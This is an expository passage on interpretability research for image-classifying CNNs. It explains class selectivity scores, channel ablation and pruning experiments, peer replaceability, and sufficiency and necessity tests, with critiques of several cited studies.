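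A channel's average activation on pictures of clocks is evidence that the channel is associated with clocks. Ablation intervenes on the channel itself, whereas Gupta and Kumar's patch swaps changed the image. Researchers have often tested whether a channel's association with a class predicts the effect of ablating it, mostly using a score called class selectivity.

### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted this score from neuroscience. It compares a channel's average activation on its preferred class with its average on all the other classes:

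$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here μ_max is the channel's average activation, over images and positions, for the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is the same average for the remaining classes. If a channel averages 6 on digital clocks and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A channel that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

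Four invented channels in a network with 1,000 classes show what the score measures:

| Channel | Average activation | Average over the other 999 classes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks | 6 on one class, 0 on the rest | 0 | 1.00 |
| Clocks and cauliflowers | 6 on two classes, 0 on the rest | 0.006 | 0.998 |
| Dog fur | 6 on 100 classes, 0 on the rest | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Clocks, with a constant background | 6 on one class, 2 on the rest | 2 | 0.50 |

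The polysemantic channel in the second row gets an almost perfect score because one extra class barely changes an average over 999 classes. So high selectivity is not evidence that a channel is monosemantic. The score also depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, the channel for clocks and cauliflowers would get 0.80.

### Removing selective channels

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the test loss rose. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. In the ResNet-50, removing selective channels also did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

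The figure of −0.428 combines all the layers, which may exaggerate the relationship. Selectivity rose with depth, while removals did more damage in early layers, so selectivity and damage would be negatively correlated overall even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they found most of the negative relationship in the early layers and no relationship in later ones.

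They removed channels by setting them to zero because setting them to their average activation did more damage. This is probably because a selective channel is at zero on most images, so fixing a channel that detects clocks at its average, for example, adds a weak signal for clocks to every image. The measured importance of a channel therefore depends partly on how the experimenter removes it.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or generating their preferred images, may be misleading. They also noted that they had measured only class selectivity. A channel selective for fur or vertical stripes can still have low class selectivity, so their results may not apply to it.

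### Damage to one class or to all of them

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that a unit's selectivity does predict the damage from removing it when accuracy is measured on individual classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy is the average over classes, so a fall of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 73 points summed across all 365, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for about half of that.

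Removing a single unit from the last convolutional layer never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half of the layer's units, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to lower overall accuracy less, but to lower accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

Suppose a network classifies images into 1,000 classes. Removing channel A lowers accuracy on clocks by 40 points and affects no other class, while removing channel B lowers accuracy on every class by 0.5 points. Overall accuracy falls by 0.04 points without A and by 0.5 points without B, so B seems about 12 times as important. But A seems 80 times as important as B if the channels are compared by their effect on the worst-affected class. Morcos and colleagues' result is compatible with the later one because the two studies measured different kinds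 of damage.

Even if removing a channel had only random effects, some class would lose the most accuracy. Suppose a removal changes whether the network is right on 4% of images, half in each direction. With 50 test images per class, as in the ImageNet experiments, the worst of 1,000 classes would lose about 10 percentage points by chance. With 200 per class, as in the scene experiments, the worst of 365 would lose about 4. The scene results are therefore hard to explain by chance, but moderate drops in single ImageNet classes should be interpreted more cautiously.

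As a control, the study also rotated the layer's activations and removed random directions instead of units, which did less damage to the worst-affected class. The classes that lost accuracy were usually related to what the removed unit responds to. For example, removing a unit that responds to waterfalls hurt accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

Selectivity can also help predict which class is harmed most when a unit is removed. A simple classifier that received each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes correctly identified this class for 38% of the units in two networks outside its training data, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

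Most classes also depend on several channels. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units matter to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none, and that several units often represent the same feature.

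### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can't show whether a network needed selective channels in the first place, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They added the average selectivity of the channels to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \cdot \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Penalizing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny-ImageNet. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

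Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalized networks had kept the same class detectors in combinations of channels. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had lowered selectivity in these too.

These results don't show that polysemantic channels work better than monosemantic ones. A channel gets a low score only if its average activation is similar for every class. Such a channel could respond to many unrelated objects, or to a single feature, such as an edge, that appears in all classes. The score also averages over positions, so a low-scoring channel could still carry information about the class in where it is active in the image.

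*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training data. It then fell in the first three of the network's four stages and stayed high in the last. Penalizing it in the earlier stages from the start of training lowered final accuracy, but starting the penalty after five passes made little difference. Selective channels may therefore help a network learn even if it can later do without them.

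Ranadive and colleagues also removed growing numbers of channels, starting with the most selective. This did less damage than removing channels at random in the first three stages, but more in the last stage, which contains channel 1660. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relationship in later layers, but they removed one channel at a time. A single clock channel may be dispensable while other clock channels remain, but not once those are gone too. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* also describes a study in which selectivity seemed mildly beneficial only when the experimenters removed several units together.

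### Relevance and replaceability

A channel may carry a lot of information about the answer and still be safe to remove if other channels can take over. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured these two properties separately. They trained a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 and a MobileNetV2 (a compact network designed for phones) on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

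Two measures describe a channel's place in its own layer. Input capture is higher when the channel's pre-activation varies more across images:

$$I_X(i) = \tfrac12 \log\!\left(1 + \frac{s_i}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

Here *s_i* is the variance of channel *i*'s pre-activation, and σ₀² is the median of these variances in the layer. Peer overlap measures how strongly the channel correlates with the other channels of its layer, its peers:

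$$\bar R_X(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} -\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_{ij}^2)$$

*N* is the number of channels and ρ_ij is the correlation between channels *i* and *j*. Channels with high input capture and low overlap should be hard to replace.

Task information is calculated from a correlation in the same way:

$$I(T;Y_i) = -\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_{T,i}^2)$$

The margin *T* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and ρ_T,i is the correlation between *T* and the channel's average activation.

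The average correlation between input capture and task information was about 0.7 in untrained networks, fell quickly during training, and was 0.012 in the trained networks. Safaai and colleagues take this as evidence that training separates the two properties.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimates of task information are unreliable. A second estimator, which doesn't assume a linear relationship, produced a channel ranking whose correlation with the first was only 0.02 to 0.10. Estimates that agree this little would be unlikely to correlate with the effect of removing a channel, even if the true task information did.

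The margin is also a poor measure of relevance to a single class. Suppose a channel responds only to clocks, and the network recognises clocks with the same average margin as other classes. The channel's activation would be uncorrelated with the margin, so its task information would be zero even if the network could not recognise clocks without it. Safaai and colleagues also tried other targets, including one based on class labels, which should be fairer to such a channel. The correlation with input capture was still only 0.095.

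Peer overlap has a different problem, which is that it can give a low score to a channel with a near-copy. Suppose one channel in a 512-channel layer has a correlation of 0.99 with one peer and is unrelated to the other 510. Its overlap is about 0.004, while a channel with a correlation of 0.1 with every peer gets 0.005. The first channel therefore looks slightly less replaceable, even though a single peer could replace it almost perfectly.

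### Replacing a channel with its peers

Safaai and colleagues also tested replaceability more directly. They removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and measured the rise in loss. They then replaced each missing channel's activation with a linear prediction from eight of its peers and measured the loss again. If removal raises the loss by 0.010 and the replacement reduces that rise to 0.003, the replacement has undone 70% of the rise.

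When removing a channel raised the loss by more than 0.001, the replacement reduced that increase in 84.3% of cases, with a median reduction of 68.7%. Much of what these channels contributed was therefore also available elsewhere in the layer.

How well the peers could reconstruct a channel's activation only modestly predicted how much damage they recovered. The rank correlation was 0.423, compared with 0.225 for task information. Among channels with similar task information, the correlation for peer reconstruction fell to 0.218. A perfect reconstruction would recover all the damage, but one with a low average error might not, because the peers could reproduce a channel well on most images and fail on the few where the network's answer depends on it.

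The scores were even worse at predicting the damage from removal alone. Ranking channels by low input capture gave a correlation of 0.125 with low damage, and adding a measure of how well a few peers explain the channel raised this to 0.171. In a larger analysis of about 130,000 channel measurements, the size of a channel's weights accounted for 2.5% of the variation in damage within a layer, while input capture and peer overlap together accounted for 3.8%.

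One reason may be that the later layers have fixed weights and rely on the removed channel, even though other channels could supply the same signal. In the replacement experiment, the researchers added the missing connection themselves.

### Removing many channels and retraining

Retraining lets the network make such connections itself. Engineers often make a network faster by pruning it, which means removing channels and then briefly retraining it. Safaai and colleagues removed between 10% and 95% of the channels, choosing them by different scores, and retrained for up to 200 batches of images. They compared how much accuracy the networks kept for the same reduction in computation.

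The best scores based on input capture and peer overlap beat the best scores based on task information in all three networks. The margins were 8.0 points for ResNet-18 (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 10.4), 6.6 for VGG-16 (4.9 to 8.6) and 10.1 for MobileNetV2 (9.3 to 11.0). The same ordering held in 11 other combinations of network and dataset.

On ResNet-18, however, the winning method also used its own rule for how many channels to remove from each layer. A simpler score based on input capture and peer overlap beat the best task-based score by only 1.9 points, so much of the winning method's margin may come from that rule.

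Pruning by weight size, which removes the channels with the smallest weights, did 9.7 points better than the best local score on VGG-16 but much worse on the other two networks. A further comparison, over a narrower range of savings, included random removal:

| How channels were chosen | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from input capture and peer overlap | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
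| Best score from task information | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Weight size | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

Removing channels at random worked better than using the best local score on VGG-16, and better than using the best task-based score on both VGG-16 and ResNet-18. A likely reason is that random removal takes a similar share of channels from every layer, while a single ranking for the whole network can remove almost all of one layer's channels. If so, these results partly reflect how the removals were spread across layers, and are weaker evidence about which channels matter within a layer.

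Safaai and colleagues suggest that weight size works well on VGG-16 because, apart from differences in weight size, its channels vary less in input capture than MobileNetV2's do. But by their own figures, ResNet-18's channels vary even less, and weight size did badly there, so the exception remains unexplained.

### Testing sufficiency and necessity

A stronger test checks both whether activating a set of channels produces an answer and whether removing them prevents it. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) runs both checks on a small CIFAR-10 network with 224 channels. They are part of the paper's Manifestation Unit Protocol, a format for storing facts about a network's components so that people can search them in ordinary language.

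The protocol scores selectivity by how unevenly a channel's average activation is spread over the ten classes:

$$s = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log 10}$$

*H* is the entropy, and *p* is each class's share of the channel's total activation. A channel that responds to only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to two scores 0.70. The score is a single number for the whole channel, so ranking the classes within a channel requires another measure, such as their average activations.

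For each class, Chouman and colleagues selected eight channels for which that class ranked first. To test sufficiency, they multiplied these channels' activations by 30, 50 or 70 on images of another class. A trial succeeded if the prediction switched to the target class and its probability rose by more than 0.1. To test necessity, they set the eight channels to zero on images that the network had classified correctly.

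| Channels chosen by | Prediction switched to the target | Loss of accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity, with the target class ranked first | 76.3% | 38.3 points |
| Selectivity alone | 58.9% | |
| Random choice | 6.7% | 3.6 points |

These are large differences, and the random control shows that not just any eight channels would work. Requiring the target class to rank first raised the success rate by 17.4 points. This may be because some of the other channels were mixed, since amplifying a channel that responds to both cats and dogs could push the prediction towards the wrong animal.

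The test shows that raising these channels to 30 to 70 times their normal activation can force an answer, but not that their normal activity is enough to produce it. Activations that large are probably far outside anything the network produces on photographs. Keeping only these channels at their normal values and removing the rest would test whether their normal activity is enough.

The necessity test is more convincing because it uses normal images. But comparing the selected channels with random ones doesn't show that the damage is specific to the target class. Removing eight very active channels might lower accuracy on every class. To rule this out, one would also need to remove the eight "dog" channels and measure accuracy on the other nine classes.

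Deer were an exception, as removing the selected channels lowered accuracy on deer by only 4.7 points more than removing random ones did. Chouman and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of channels selective for deer. They also acknowledge that labelling a channel by its top class is inadequate for polysemantic units. For instance, if a channel responded slightly more to horses than to deer, the protocol would list it only under horses.

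### What removal can reveal about a mixed channel

Removing a channel may do no harm because another channel supplies the same signal. Suppose the network needs a signal of at least 1 to answer "clock", and two identical channels each supply 1. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes it wrong. A researcher who tested each channel separately would conclude that neither matters, although both respond to clocks and the network uses their signal. So a harmless removal is not evidence that a channel is meaningless or that its name is wrong.

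A drop in accuracy after removing a channel doesn't confirm the channel's name either. The bed unit might respond to pillows or folded blankets, which also appear in bedrooms and youth hostels, and removing it would lower accuracy on the same classes. Removing channel 1660 would probably lower accuracy on cauliflowers, and a researcher who didn't also check digital clocks could take that as support for the incomplete name "cauliflower".

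A full list of the damaged classes is more informative than the worst one alone, but it doesn't settle whether a channel is polysemantic. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing one unit hurt accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The list makes the unit look polysemantic, but its top-activating images suggest that it responds to one thing found on all three, trade signs on a white background.

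A channel can also be easier to replace for one concept than for another. Suppose clocks and cauliflowers each account for half of the variation in a channel's activation, and its peers can reconstruct its response to clocks perfectly but its response to cauliflowers not at all. Its reconstruction score would be about 0.5, but removing it might impair the network's recognition of cauliflowers and not clocks.

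If other channels can't compensate for the loss of either concept, removing a mixed channel harms both, and the experimenter can't measure each effect separately. The combined damage could make the mixed channel look more important than a monosemantic one, even if each of its concepts matters less. Splitting the channel first, as Bağcı and colleagues did to remove objects from captions, lets the experimenter test each concept on its own.

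Joshi and colleagues consider claims about what would have happened on a single input the hardest to verify. Such claims are easier to verify when they concern a channel, because a researcher can set the channel to zero and run the classifier again on the same photograph. They remain hard to verify when they concern a concept. To find out whether the network would still have output "clock" without detecting the digits, the researcher needs to remove the digits from the network's activations and change nothing else. Setting a polysemantic channel to zero removes too much if the channel also carries other information about the photograph, and too little if other channels also detect the digits.
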